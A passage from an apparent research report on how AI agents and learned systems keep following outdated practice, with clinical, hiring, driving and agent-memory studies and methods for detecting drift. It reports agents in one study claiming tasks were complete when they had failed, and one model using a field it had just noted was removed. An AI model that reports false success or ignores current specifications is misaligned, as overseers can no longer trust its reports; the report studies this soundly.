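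No published study seems to have followed a model trained on clinicians' own records through the reversal of a guideline. Studies of language models can only partly fill this gap. Medical texts usually carry dates, and new guidelines often list the advice they replace, so a language model's training data at least includes the information that advice changes. A hospital's order log contains the old and new orders but no record of why the clinicians switched.

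Records can also become outdated when definitions change, even if treatment does not. *Machine unlearning as a governance imperative for clinical AI* gives the example of heart failure, which doctors classify partly by ejection fraction, the share of blood the heart pumps out with each beat. The thresholds have changed, so a diagnosis recorded ten years ago may not match the current definition. If a model learned to link the old label to a treatment, somebody would have to correct the labels as well as discard old treatments. The paper argues that this is a risk but does not test it.

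Another kind of hospital software uses past practice as the standard of correctness. *A digital physician peer to automatically detect erroneous prescriptions in radiotherapy* describes a program that compares a new radiotherapy prescription with earlier ones and flags it for human review if it is too unusual. The developers accept that it will flag some rare but correct prescriptions, and think those deserve a second look anyway. After a change of protocol, however, the first prescriptions for the new treatment would be the unusual ones, and a prescription that followed the old protocol would not be flagged.

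The developers chose to have the program learn from data partly so that it could keep up with their fast-changing field. They also cleaned the database by hand, and their method averages over past cases to limit the damage from any single remaining error. Averaging does not correct for an outdated prescription that everyone used to write.

### Separating what surgeons did from what worked

A hospital can also model past treatment separately from its results. Schwartz and Georgiadis (2025), in *Evidence Based Gait Analysis Interpretation Tools (EB-GAIT)*, did this at Gillette Children's in Minnesota, which treats children who have difficulty walking, most of them with cerebral palsy. One set of models estimates how likely the centre would have been to perform each of 12 operations on a particular leg. Another predicts how the leg would change with and without the operation. The records go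 back to 1994 and include 2,090 patients.

The models of past treatment are effectively clones, though they are not called that, and their developers describe the centre's historical results as "modest, stagnant, and unpredictable". Earlier research had identified the bad habit of recommending an operation to rotate the thigh bone for some children whose feet already pointed in a normal direction when they walked. The paper applies the motto "Propensity is not fate" to its own recommendations, meaning that they need not follow past practice.

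Even so, children did better when surgeons had followed the centre's usual practice. Legs whose operations agreed strongly with the historical pattern improved by about 10 points on an overall score of how close a child's walk is to a typical one, while the average change was about zero for legs whose operations went against the pattern. This fits Bowman's theory about managers, but surgeons may have departed from the usual practice for the most difficult cases, which would weaken the evidence.

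The models also take the date into account, so they give new patients lower estimates for operations that the centre has performed less and less over the years. In the paper's example patient, this trend was the only factor counting against a calf operation on the affected leg. The date helps a model follow what surgeons do now, but it is not evidence that the newer practice works better.

Schwartz and Georgiadis estimated the benefit by simulating several ways of deciding who should have the thigh operation. Under current practice, 26% of legs had it, and those legs gained 6 points on the walking score. Following only the model that copied past practice increased the number of operations without significantly improving results. Following only the outcome model improved results for the treated legs, but made them slightly worse for the untreated ones and slightly increased the number of operations.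 Requiring both models to agree cut the share of legs treated to 15% and doubled the predicted gain to 12 points, while untreated legs did as well as before.

The copy alone increased surgery because the developers trained each model on equal numbers of treated and untreated legs, as most legs never have a given operation. The model then recommends surgery when a leg resembles the treated group more than the untreated one, which is a lower threshold than the surgeons had applied. The surgeons had performed the thigh operation on 25% of legs in the data. The model detected 74% of those cases and correctly rejected 72% of the others, so it would recommend the operation for 0.25 × 0.74 + 0.75 × 0.28, or about 40% of all legs. For an operation that 4% of legs had received, the same calculation gives 27%. A plain clone, trained without this routine adjustment, would have kept the proportions in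 the records.

The predicted gain from using both models may be too high, because the outcome model both helps to choose the legs and predicts the result. Any chosen leg whose benefit it overestimates makes the policy look better than it is. Schwartz and Georgiadis call for a study across several centres, since Gillette's habits may not suit another hospital, and they do not recommend following the models blindly. At the time of publication, Gillette had been using the reports for about a year to supplement its normal discussions. Pairing the models also requires past outcomes for both choices, which Gillette has because its surgeons often disagreed.

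### The admissions program at St George's

In the 1970s, staff at St George's Hospital Medical School in London read about 2,000 applications a year and decided whom to interview. Geoffrey Franglen, a member of staff, wrote a program to save them work and make the decisions more consistent. According to *A Blot on the Profession*, an editorial in the *British Medical Journal* in March 1988, he studied how the selectors chose and adjusted the program until, by 1979, its scores correlated 90–95% with theirs. By 1982 the program was doing all the initial selection.

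The selectors had been marking down women and people from ethnic minorities, and the program did the same. The application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from the applicant's surname and place of birth. As many as 60 applicants a year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or race. According to the editorial, the program introduced no new bias but reflected what was already there. Franglen had measured the program's success by its agreement with the selectors, and that high agreement meant it had copied their discrimination too.

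This practice was unsafe in the sense used in this report because the Race Relations Act had made such racial discrimination unlawful in 1976, before the program reached that level of agreement. If the selectors' habits were older than the Act, the practice was also partly obsolete.

The school's overall figures showed little sign of a problem, since about 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School. The program came to light because two senior lecturers, Joe Collier and Aggrey Burke, already studied discrimination in medical schools and had recently published an article about it. Collier (2020), in *a racist episode a necessary reminder*, recalls that Franglen replied to him, "It used to be worse". The two lecturers wrote to the Commission for Racial Equality the next day, in December 1986, more than four years after the program had taken over.

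The person who operated the software had known earlier and had told a superior, who took no action. Many of the staff did not know what the program contained, and the commission criticised those who did for not reporting it. In February 1988 the commission found that the school had broken the law.

St George's stopped using the program, tried to contact people who might have suffered, and offered places to three applicants it had rejected. The commission recommended that everyone involved in selection find out what such a program contains, and that no one have sole responsibility for any stage. It also wanted application forms to ask about race. Without that information, a school could not compare how it treated different groups of applicants.

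The case shows that an organisation can copy a harmful habit very accurately and then fail to notice it for years. It doesn't show how common this is. It also doesn't show whether the program treated applicants worse than the selectors would have, because from 1982 there were no human decisions at that stage for comparison. Franglen's remark suggests that things may even have improved, although he could have meant an earlier version of the program. The program may still have made the discrimination more consistent. An applicant with a foreign name might once have reached a selector who didn't care about it, but after 1982 the same formula assessed every applicant.

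### Amazon's recruiting tool

Amazon's attempt to automate reviewing CVs is better known, but it is less clear what the system copied. In October 2018, Reuters reported, citing people familiar with the project, that a team had started work on it in 2014. Its models rated job applicants from one to five stars, using patterns found in CVs sent to Amazon over ten years, most of them from men. By 2015 the company had realised that the ratings for software developers and other technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The models marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges.

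Amazon's engineers edited the models to ignore those terms, but the models could still have sorted candidates unfairly in other ways. Many unrelated words could reveal an applicant's sex, so deleting the obvious ones would leave the pattern in the data. The models also often recommended unqualified people, so bias was only part of the reason Amazon gave up on them and eventually disbanded the team.

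There is direct evidence that the program at St George's matched selectors' decisions. The public account of Amazon's tool describes ten years of CVs but does not make clear how much the models learned from recruiters' choices and how much from the mix of applicants. The tool's influence on hiring is also uncertain. Reuters reported that recruiters looked at its recommendations but never relied on them alone, while Amazon said its recruiters had never used it to evaluate candidates. The case supports the view that old records can make a model prefer the kind of person a company used to employ. It provides little evidence of what would have happened to applicants, and it does not involve a change in hiring rules that the model failed to follow.

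### Tesla and stop signs

Many US drivers only slow down at stop signs, although the law requires a complete halt. Tesla's software has rolled through stop signs too, but in the best-documented episode it had not learned to do so from the cars' owners.

In early 2022, Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars running a test version of its driver-assistance software because of a "rolling stop" feature. According to the recall report Tesla filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety regulator, the feature let a car pass through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 miles per hour. The car had to detect no relevant moving vehicles, pedestrians or cyclists nearby, visibility had to be good enough, and every road into the junction had to have a speed limit of 30 miles per hour or less. Engineers wrote these conditions. They may well have had human drivers in mind, but they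 chose the behavior deliberately, and Tesla had told users that one of the driving profiles might perform rolling stops. After meetings with the regulator, Tesla switched the feature off with a software update. It knew of no crashes that the feature had caused.

A larger recall in February 2023 again listed failures to stop completely at stop signs, among other problems. Tesla had not yet widely released the version of its software that relies on a neural network to drive from camera images, so this recall is also poor evidence of a habit learned from drivers.

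Tesla did later train its software to imitate people. An excerpt from Walter Isaacson's biography of Elon Musk, published in September 2023, describes engineers replacing hand-written rules for choosing the car's path with a network that learned from what human drivers had done. By early 2023 they had processed 10 million frames of video from customers' cars. They copied only some drivers. People graded the clips, and Musk told them to look for what a five-star Uber driver would do.

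That kind of selection should remove dangerous and clumsy driving, but it is less likely to remove rolling stops. A passenger might give five stars to a driver who slows to walking pace at an empty junction and then carries on. If most of the approved clips showed this, a network trained on them would tend to do the same. Graders who valued smooth driving could even make rolling stops more common in the training data than on the road. To teach full stops by imitation, Tesla would have to look specifically for drivers who made them, including those whose passengers found the stops slightly annoying.

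## Experiments on language models and agents

Outsiders cannot easily find out what Tesla's network learned from its drivers. Language models are easier to study, because researchers can give a model the same task many times, with and without a record of past work, and change the correct procedure between runs. Researchers have tested for old practice in a model's weights using code that strangers wrote, and in an agent's memory using mostly the agent's own earlier runs, rather than a log of an organisation's work.

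### Outdated functions in generated code

Language models learn to program largely from code that people have written, so public code serves as a kind of log. Much of it calls functions from libraries, which are collections of ready-made code. When the maintainers of a library *deprecate* a function, they advise programmers to stop using it, usually name a replacement, and often remove the old function later. The maintainers of SciPy, a library for scientific computing, deprecated scipy.histogram, and programmers now call numpy.histogram instead. Older programs that used scipy.histogram were correct when they were written.

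*LLMs Meet Library Evolution* (2025), by Chong Wang and colleagues, measured how often language models use deprecated functions when completing code for eight Python libraries. The rates were 25% to 38%, according to a summary in *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026). The main cause was the age of the training data, according to *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026). Removing the oldest code would only partly help. Programmers are slow to give up deprecated functions, according to a 2012 finding cited in *Stdlib or Third-Party?* (2026), so recent code contains them too.

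Other early tests required code for a specific version of a library. GitChameleon (2024) had 116 such problems, and GPT-4o solved 39.9% of them with ten attempts at each. In GitChameleon 2.0, the best models solved 48% to 51%. A model can fail these problems by using a function that is too new or too old, so the scores measure how well it distinguishes between versions. *CodeUpdateArena* (2024) found it hard to edit a model's knowledge of functions that had changed, as Xu, Yin and colleagues report in *Experience Rot* (2026).

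Ashik and colleagues tested whether models can apply a new rule given in the prompt, without retraining. They used 270 changes to Python libraries, all from versions released after December 2023, so the changes were unlikely to be in the models' training data. They gave eleven models a short description of each change and asked for a working example. About 75% of the examples used the new function at least partly, and about 43% of those ran. When the prompt also included the full documentation, 66% ran. Asking the models to reason first, or to check their answer against the documentation, added about 11 percentage points.

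Outdated practice explains only some of these failures. Of the 270 changes, 97 were new functions, for which the models had no earlier practice to repeat. Among the examples that failed to adopt a change, 42% left the function out and 16% used the old one. The models tested, which included GPT-4o-mini, were also weaker than today's best, and there do not seem to be comparable results for the newest models.

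The models in that study had to answer without running their code. A coding agent that runs its program will see an error message if a function no longer exists, and can then look for the replacement. A deprecated function that still works produces a warning at most. The photograph rule is like a deprecated function that still works, because the insurer's software will still accept an approval without an invoice.

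### Agents that follow stored examples

An agent with a memory can pick up an old practice without any training. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied three agents that store past tasks and retrieve the most similar ones as examples. One wrote code to answer clinicians' questions about medical records, one planned a car's path, and one identified attacks on a network. The more a new task resembled a stored one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output. The researchers call this *experience-following*.

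This is useful when the stored output is right. To see what happens when it is wrong, they compared four rules for what to store. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent got right or, for the driving agent, the percentage of paths close enough to the correct one.

| What goes into the memory | Medical records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed set of correct examples | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
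| Every run | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Runs that a language model approves | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Runs that match the correct answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

The agents did worse when they stored everything than when they stored nothing new, and two of them did much worse. An agent that retrieves a wrong answer tends to repeat it, and if the system saves the result, the agent retrieves the error in later tasks. When the researchers replaced the driving agent's stored outputs with correct ones, its results improved at once.

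They also tried deleting examples that had repeatedly led to poor results. When they judged results against the correct answers, deletion raised the medical agent's score from 38.9% to 42.7% and the network agent's from 63.3% to 67.7%. When a language model judged the results, deletion lowered the network agent's score from 60.7% to 53.1%. The effect of deletion therefore depends on the standard used to judge results. If the insurer graded stored claims by what its clerks used to do, the software would keep the photograph approvals and might delete the first claims with invoices.

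In one version of the experiment, the mix of tasks changed over time, but the correct answer to each task stayed the same. An example could therefore be wrong from the start or unhelpful, but it could not go out of date.

### When a tool changes without notice

In Experience Rot, Xu and colleagues built a small calendar, a task list and a mail service, each in two versions that differed in one detail. For example, the agent had to list participants under "attendees" in one version of the calendar and under "guests" in the other. Other differences changed what a number meant, so that priority 1 was the highest in one version and the lowest in the other.

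If an agent used the old form, the service still reported that it had accepted the request, but it ignored the part it didn't recognise or gave the number its new meaning. If an agent used "attendees" in the wrong version, for example, the event was saved to the calendar with no participants. The agent could search the current documentation at any time, and it could read back the stored event to check it.

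Six models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash, MiniMax-M3 and Qwen3.8-Flash, did the same final tasks under three conditions. In the first, the agent had no earlier experience of the service. In the second, it had completed a similar task on the current version. In the third, it had completed a similar task on the other version. The researchers used only runs in which the earlier task had succeeded, so the experience was always correct when the agent gained it. The study, including the tests of remedies, took more than 12,000 runs.

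| What changed | No experience | Valid experience | Out-of-date experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of a number, which the documentation does not explain | 63% | 100% | 23% |
| Meaning of a number, which the documentation explains | 88% | 100% | 42% |
| Field or value, listed only in the documentation | 100% | 100% | 26% |
| Field or value, also listed in the tool's definition | 100% | 100% | 49% |

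The first row is probably the most realistic, since real documentation often leaves such details out. Agents with no experience had to guess how the service numbered months. They succeeded in every run when January was month 1, and in 40% of runs when it was month 0. Agents that had done one earlier task on the current version did not need to guess. But when the service had changed since the earlier task, agents succeeded 40 percentage points less often than those with no experience.

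The failures in the last row are harder to excuse because the agent receives the tool's definition, which lists the fields the tool accepts, with every request. The definition listed "guests", but about half of the experienced agents' runs still failed, mostly because the agents had copied the old field. In one run, GLM-5.3-Flash noted that the definition no longer included the duration_minutes field, then used it anyway: "The tool accepted duration_minutes before. I'll do the same."

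Experience also made the agents less likely to look things up. Agents without experience looked up the fields in every run when only the documentation listed them, and consulted the documentation in 70% of runs when it explained that a number had changed its meaning. Agents with experience, whether valid or out of date, looked anything up first in at most 6% of runs. Those with valid experience and those with outdated experience referred to the earlier task about as often in their written reasoning, so a reader of that reasoning could not have told which agents were about to fail.

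The agents' reports did not reveal most of the failures either. With complete documentation, 347 of the 348 failed runs ended with a message that the task was done, as did 92% of failed runs with incomplete documentation. These messages had some basis, because the service had replied that it accepted the request.

Success depended mostly on whether the agent read back the stored record. In one set of 350 runs with complete documentation and out-of-date experience, agents used the old form first and then read back the result in 97 runs, and they corrected the error in 94 of those. Of the 184 runs in which agents used the old form and did not read back the result, 183 failed. Models differed widely. Qwen3.8-Flash read back the result every time and succeeded in all of its runs in this set, while MiniMax-M3 never did and succeeded in 5%. Whether an agent recovers from an old practice may therefore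 depend more on the model than on the practice.

### Stored notes and longer histories

In the main experiment, the earlier task was still in the conversation. Xu and colleagues also tested other kinds of memory, using final tasks that required information from the earlier one, such as who was on a review panel.

| Where the experience was stored | Success, valid | Success, out of date | Looked up the documentation first, out of date |
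|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier conversation | 100% | 47% | 2% |
| Notes file the agent wrote | 99% | 72% | 24% |
| Retrieved parts of those notes | 96% | 76% | 34% |
| Script the agent wrote, with notes | 91% | 61% | 27% |

Notes harmed the agents' performance less than a full conversation did. Agents that worked from notes also looked things up more often, but the researchers did not test whether one caused the other. The agents nearly always carried over the right content, such as the right people, but failed by putting it in the old form. Between 60% and 73% of the notes files recorded the old field or value.

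Agents with more experience did worse after a change. With complete documentation, their success rate fell from 46% with one earlier task to 33% with three and 26% with ten, while agents whose experience was still valid succeeded in at least 97% of runs. By the tenth task, none of the agents looked anything up. The effect may level off, since the drop from three tasks to ten was smaller than the drop from one to three, but nobody has tested the thousands of examples that an operator's log would supply.

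Xu and colleagues note that this behaviour resembles that of people in the water-jar experiments, in which more practice with one method made a simpler one harder to find. They do not claim that the causes are the same.

The services were synthetic, the tasks were short, and each change affected a single detail. Real updates often change several things at once and produce some error messages, which would give an agent more warning. The agents also ran in a very simple program, and commercial systems may add their own checks. But silent changes are common enough to matter. The paper cites a test in which four out of five commercial services ignored an unrecognised field without reporting an error. Todoist, a task-list service, treats priority 1 as the highest in some of its interfaces and the lowest in others.

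### Remedies and what they cost

Xu and colleagues then tried to correct agents that had out-of-date experience by adding something to the final task. The table gives the success rate and the average number of times the agent called the model, which is a rough measure of cost. Agents with valid experience needed about three calls. (The system prompt is the block of standing instructions at the start of an agent's input.)

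| Remedy | Success, complete documentation | Calls | Success, incomplete documentation | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 4.0 | 23% | 4.8 |
| Version number and notice of an update | 50% | 3.9 | | |
| Instruction to read the documentation, in the system prompt | 29% | 4.0 | | |
| The same instruction, in the request | 99% | 3.7 | 25% | 5.1 |
| The documentation itself, in the system prompt | 54% | 3.5 | | |
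| The documentation itself, in the request | 99% | 2.9 | | |
| Instruction to read back the result and correct it | 91% | 6.5 | 69% | 10.6 |
| Service returns the stored record after each change | 79% | 4.6 | | |

Announcing an update hardly helped. The notice did not describe the change. It gave a date and pointed to the documentation, which few agents checked.

The instruction to read the documentation first helped greatly at the end of the request but did harm in the system prompt. Agents given it in the system prompt obeyed it in 98% of runs on the earlier task and only 4% on the final task. They did worse than agents with no instruction, perhaps because the conversation now also contained the old documentation. When the same words came at the end of the request, every agent searched and nearly all succeeded. When the experience was still valid, the instruction added a modest amount of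 work, raising the number of calls from 2.9 to 3.6 and the length of the input by 40%.

Reading the documentation did not help when it lacked the answer, and success stayed at 25%. Checking the result worked in both settings but took more than twice the usual number of calls, because the agents still tried the old form first and then repaired it. Having the service return the stored record took fewer calls but was less reliable. In 59 of the 77 remaining failures, the agent received a plainly wrong record and did not try again.

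The instruction "always obtain an invoice" may have little effect at the top of a claims agent's standing instructions and work much better if a manager attaches it to each claim. However, these agents held the old practice in their memory, and an agent that has learned it from 30,000 training examples may be harder to correct this way.

### Withdrawn rules and changed circumstances

The tools in *Experience Rot* changed without notice. When an organisation replaces a rule, it usually announces the change, and the announcement may be in a file the agent can open. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, Nakayashiki (2026) tested whether agents would open such a file.

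Each agent inherited six one-line memories about a business and could check the records behind two of them before deciding how to respond to a competitor's price cut. One memory recorded that a targeted discount had driven customers away and that the business must not use one again. A later record withdrew that rule. An agent that checked this memory would receive both records, so one check was enough to learn that the rule had been withdrawn.

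Agents usually spent both checks on other memories. In the main run they checked the rule in 20% of cases, compared with 67% when the researcher replaced the bad result and the prohibition with neutral wording. They followed the rule in 116 of the 150 decisions (77%) where it had been withdrawn. All 32 agents that had seen the newer record acted on it, while only 2 of the other 118 made the choice it allowed. When the researcher used one of the two checks to deliver the right record, agents followed it in 145 of 150 decisions. Ten more models, mostly from other companies, behaved similarly.

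Agents checked the rule far more often when checks were plentiful. When they could check four of the six memories, they included the rule in 89% of runs, more often than random choice would. Showing the date of the latest record beside every memory made no clear difference. With a general one-sentence instruction to prioritize memories that state a limit on a possible action, agents checked the rule almost every time, and up-to-date decisions rose from 16 in 150 to all 150.

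That sentence might not help the insurer. The withdrawn rule in the experiment was a prohibition, so agents that followed it were too cautious, but the photograph rule is a permission. An agent that looks first at memories stating limits would have little reason to check one recording that a photograph is enough.

Agents that could see the correction nearly always followed it in Nakayashiki's experiment, but often did not in Experience Rot. The difference may be due to how explicit the correction was. Nakayashiki's archive stated that a newer record had replaced the old one, while the tool's definition in Experience Rot listed "guests" and did not mention "attendees". If that is the reason, anyone who updates an agent should name the practice that has ended as well as the one that replaces it. No one has yet compared the two kinds of wording directly.

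*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents 400 scenarios in which a later remark makes an earlier memory out of date without contradicting it. For example, a user who cycles to work mentions months later that they have broken a leg. The researchers gave each model three kinds of request. In this example, they were a direct question about whether the user still cycled to work, a request for a bicycle maintenance plan that assumed they did, and a simple request for help with the week's commute.

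Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 55% overall, but its results varied greatly with the request. When the later remark concerned the same fact, such as a new home in another city, it recognised the change in 92% of direct questions, acted on it in 71% of ordinary requests, and challenged only 30% of requests that took the old fact for granted. When the effect was indirect, as with the broken leg, the figures were 69%, 55% and 14%.

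A claim with a photograph attached and a note asking for approval is similarly written as if the old rule still applied. An agent might therefore approve the claim even if it gives the right answer when a manager asks about the invoice rule. However, the scenarios were about people's private lives, and a written work procedure may be easier to keep current.

One memory system retrieved the later remark containing the newer information in about three-quarters of the cases with direct or misleading questions, but even then it failed 56% of the direct questions and 99% of the misleading ones. Chao and colleagues built an alternative that checks whether old memories are still valid when new information arrives, before anyone asks a question. With the same underlying model, this raised the overall score from 9% to 68%. Most of the gain came from the direct and misleading questions. On ordinary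 requests, which are closest to an agent's daily work, the new system scored 32% and 43% for the two kinds of change.

### Past runs turned into scripts and rules

Many systems condense past runs into routines, code or advice instead of storing them whole. In *SKILL.nb*, El Hattami, Chapados and Pal (2026) tested such memories against a real software change. They moved 180 tasks on GitLab, a website where programmers store and manage code, from version 15 to versions 16 and 18. Each system either started fresh on the new version or used what it had stored on version 15, which it could not update.

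On version 18 of the website, a system that stores routines from past runs completed 88 tasks when it started fresh and 62 with its old memory. Another system, which stores lessons about how to reason, completed 90 when it started fresh and 70 with its old memory. Every system that started fresh did better on version 18 than on version 15, so the newer version was not harder to use. The old memories often referred to buttons or positions on the page that no longer matched the website.

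The researchers' own system completed 110 tasks when it started fresh and 111 with its old memory. It stores each step as code, a written procedure and a statement of the step's purpose, with a test to run before and after. If the code fails a test, the agent follows the written procedure, and if that fails too, it works from the purpose alone.

Of these memory experiments, only this one used a change from a real product, so it is good evidence that old memories do harm outside invented services. But when a button moves, the old step fails in a way that a test can detect. An approval based on a photograph would pass such tests, because the page loads, the button works and the claim's status changes to "approved". The system would catch the error only if somebody had added a test for the invoice.

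Weber and Taneja, who work for a company called Pheo, argue in *Making Agents More Consistent* (2026) for turning repeated tasks into fixed scripts. They had four agents answer 42 database questions three times each. Three of the agents gave consistent answers on only 11 to 13 questions and the fourth on 26, while a script repeated its own output in all 456 checks. Weber and Taneja acknowledge that "a bad habit is as reliable as a good one", and their design still sends unusual requests to an agent that reasons afresh. At the insurer, however, the small routine claims that the photograph rule covered would be the first to go to a script.

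An error in written advice can also return after someone deletes the advice. Suppose an agent stores the advice that a photograph is enough to approve a claim, and approves 50 claims on that basis. If a manager then deletes the advice, the 50 approvals remain in the records, and the system may well write the same advice again when it next looks through them for lessons. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this *error reproduction*. They found that new advice was more likely to be associated with failure when it came from runs that had used other advice associated with failure. The comparison did not control for task difficulty, so it does not show that one error caused the next.

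Their remedy is to keep the raw records, write fresh advice for each task, and discard the advice afterwards. Across nine combinations of model and task, this approach succeeded in 59.9% of cases on average, compared with 53.5% for reusing only raw records and 49.0% for reusing stored advice. In a direct comparison, discarding the advice did better than keeping it in all four settings, by 3 to 28 percentage points. The correct way to do the tasks never changed during the experiment. If it did change, fresh advice would still come from old records, so an agent using this method could keep rediscovering the photograph rule.

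### Copying someone else's procedure

In most of these experiments the agents followed their own earlier work, whereas an agent built from a log follows an operator's work. The closest test of copying an operator is a smaller experiment in Experience Rot, in which the researchers wrote the earlier task and gave it to the agent as its history. In one history, the agent made the correct call for the version of the service used in that task, then read back the stored record and confirmed it. In the other, it made the same call and ended with a message that the task was done.

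| Earlier task | Success after a change | Read back the result |
|---|---|---|
| Agent did it | 46% | 30% |
| Researchers wrote it, with a check | 88% | 84% |
| Researchers wrote it, without a check | 58% | 17% |

The agents copied the checking step along with the outdated call, and the check let most of them repair the damage. Researchers often write such histories by hand, and Xu and colleagues caution that a history with a tidy check in it would reveal only about a fifth of the harm that the agents suffered from their own experience.

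In the last row, agents with an unchecked history read back their results less often than agents that had done the earlier task themselves, yet they succeeded more often. The paper doesn't discuss this. An agent that doesn't read back its results can almost never succeed unless it uses the current form on its first attempt. At least 41% of the runs with the unchecked history must have succeeded that way (58 minus 17), while the minimum for agents with their own experience is only 16%. So the agents may have copied another author's call less faithfully than their own. The experiment was small and each run had only one earlier task, so the same may not hold for a long log.

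The result suggests that an operator's checks are among the most valuable things in a log for someone building an agent. If a clerk always reopens a claim after saving it, a screen recording will show this and an agent may learn to do it, but an event log that records only the decision will omit it. The insurer's log also omits the clerks' calls to the garage, so an agent that learned from it would resemble the agents in the last row.

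Wrong instructions from another source do not always do much harm. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang and colleagues gave an agent written procedures prepared by another model. It completed 40% of 30 tasks with correct procedures, 23% with none and 20% with wrong ones. The last two figures differ by only about one task. The agent already failed most of the tasks without procedures, so it had much less to lose than the agents in Experience Rot, which usually succeeded without experience.

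Copied checks will also catch only some kinds of obsolete practice. In Experience Rot, the old call failed to do what the user had asked, and the stored record showed an event with no participants. If the insurer's agent approves a claim based on a photograph and then reads back the record, it will find the approved claim it intended to produce, so the check won't reveal that the practice is obsolete.

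## How to detect that an agent follows obsolete practice

The insurer's agent won't find the obsolete rule by checking its own work, so someone else has to look for it. The usual test doesn't help much. Builders withhold a random sample of the log from training, then measure how often the agent agrees with the decisions in it. The sample has the same mix of old and new claims as the whole log, so a clone that always uses the old procedure still scores 83%. It would score 0% if tested only on claims handled since the change.

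A program can score perfectly against past records and still repeat their errors. *CDSS-RM* (Zikos and DeLellis, 2018), a guide to designing decision-support software for hospitals, gives an example with six invented patients. Three had a cough and a diagnosis of flu, and three had trouble breathing and a diagnosis of COPD, a chronic lung disease. One diagnosis in each group was wrong, but nothing in the data shows which. A program that learned to diagnose flu from a cough and COPD from trouble breathing would match all six records but be right about only four of the patients. Zikos and DeLellis recommend learning from patients' outcomes instead, although a log records outcomes only for the actions people took.

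### Testing on later cases

A simple improvement is to test the agent on cases more recent than any it learned from. Zhou, Chen and Lipton (2023) develop this into a full procedure in *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time*. They choose a past date as a simulated deployment date, train a model only on records up to then, and test it on held-out records from the latest training period and on all records from each later period. Repeating this for many dates shows how quickly models become outdated, and whether they perform better when trained on the whole history or only a recent window.

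One study tested models over time on six sources of medical data, including cancer registries and a waiting list for liver transplants. Scores from random splits were mostly higher than those of any model that a hospital could have had at the time. Few researchers check for this difference. None of the 23 papers at a 2022 conference on machine learning in health tested a model over time, perhaps partly because hospitals often remove dates when they anonymise records.

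In the lung cancer data, such a test revealed a sharp fall in accuracy among models trained only on recent years. These models relied on codes for how far a cancer had spread, which the registries introduced in 1988 and stopped using in 2003. Models also trained on records from before 1988 avoided the fall. The study is good evidence that random splits overstate a model's performance when the data change. It is only indirect evidence about changes in the correct action, because most of the models predicted whether patients would survive, not what clinicians would do.

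The insurer needs little more than dated claims to run the test. A builder who trains on the first 80% of the log and tests on the rest has about 29 months for training and seven for testing. An agent that always uses the old procedure scores 17%, because the old rule still applied for about five weeks of the test period. Breaking the score down by month makes the cause much easier to see, since agreement falls from 100% to 0% in the month of the change.

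Pal and Bhattacharya (2026), in *The Stochastic Gap*, used this kind of split on a log of 251,734 purchases at a multinational company, from order to payment. They built a simulated agent that picks the step that most often followed a purchase's current state in the earliest 80% of cases. On the latest 20%, at one setting, it matched the recorded next step in 63.7% of the decisions it made itself, close to the 67.5% they had predicted from the older data. The test is close to the insurer's situation, but the study did not look for a change of rule between the two periods. It also counted whatever the staff did next as correct, so copying a bad habit that lasted through both periods would have raised the agent's score.

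Testing on later cases won't reveal every copying error either. An agent that has learned to wait for the status "awaiting invoice" will pass tests on both old and new recorded claims and fail only on live ones.

### Finding the date of a change

Testing by date is most useful when the insurer knows when its practice changed. If nobody remembers the date, a statistical test can often find it from the event log. Researchers in process mining call a change in practice like this *concept drift*.

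Bose, van der Aalst and colleagues set out the basic method in *Dealing With Concept Drifts in Process Mining* (2013). An analyst orders the cases by time and describes each one in numbers, such as how often "approve" follows "view photograph" within a few steps. The software compares a block of consecutive cases with the block just after it and calculates how likely a difference that large would be if nothing had changed. It then moves both blocks forward by one case and repeats. A sharp dip in that probability suggests a change.

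A test of the method used 6,000 simulated health insurance claims, in which the process changed four times. One description of the cases recorded only whether each activity always, sometimes or never followed another. It missed the change that required staff to notify the claimant in at least one way, when previously they could skip notification. Each kind of notice "sometimes" followed the earlier steps both before and after this change, so the description barely changed. A measure based on probabilities detected all four changes. The analyst therefore has to choose a description that captures the change before knowing what the change is.

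Larger blocks make it easier to tell a real change from chance, but they take longer to collect. Suppose the share of claims that clerks approve without opening the photograph rises from 5% to 10%. In blocks of 100 claims, the count rises from 5 to 10, and a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 18% of the time. In blocks of 400, the count rises from 20 to 40, and the probability drops to 0.7%, but the insurer would need 12 days to collect 400 claims. *A Robust and Accurate Approach to Detect Process Drifts from Event Streams* (2021) lists unreliable results from small samples and late detection among the weaknesses of such tests.

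Newer methods do better, at least on artificial logs. Kraus and van der Aa (2025), in *Machine learning-based detection of concept drift in business processes*, divide a log into 200 periods, measure how similar each period is to every other, and turn the results into an image. An image-recognition network, trained on 40,000 artificial logs with known changes, then looks for where the pattern breaks. The table gives results for 7,500 other artificial logs. A detection counted as correct if it missed the true change point by no more than 5% of the log, which would be nearly eight weeks in the insurer's log.

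| Method | Share of real changes found | Share of reported changes that were real |
|---|---|---|
| Bose and colleagues | 70% | 57% |
| ProDrift, a 2017 method | 31% | 76% |
| Kraus and van der Aa | 77% | 90% |

ProDrift found 60% of the changes in clean logs but under 1% when 30% of the cases contained random errors, whereas the errors barely affected the new method. The new method correctly identified only 62% of gradual changes, compared with 76% of sudden ones. Gradual changes matter in office work because staff often adopt a new rule a few at a time. Results on real logs are harder to judge because nobody has a list of the true changes. In one hospital's log, the new method found a single break in mid-2006, while an older tool had also reported one in November 2005.

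These tests only find changes in a log, so they don't show whether an agent is out of date. To find out, the insurer would have to run the same test on the clerks' log and the agent's. After a rule change, both logs should show a break at about the same time. If only the clerks' log does, the agent has probably kept the old rule. If the clerks also ignored the new rule, neither log will show a break.

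### Checking the agent's steps against the procedure

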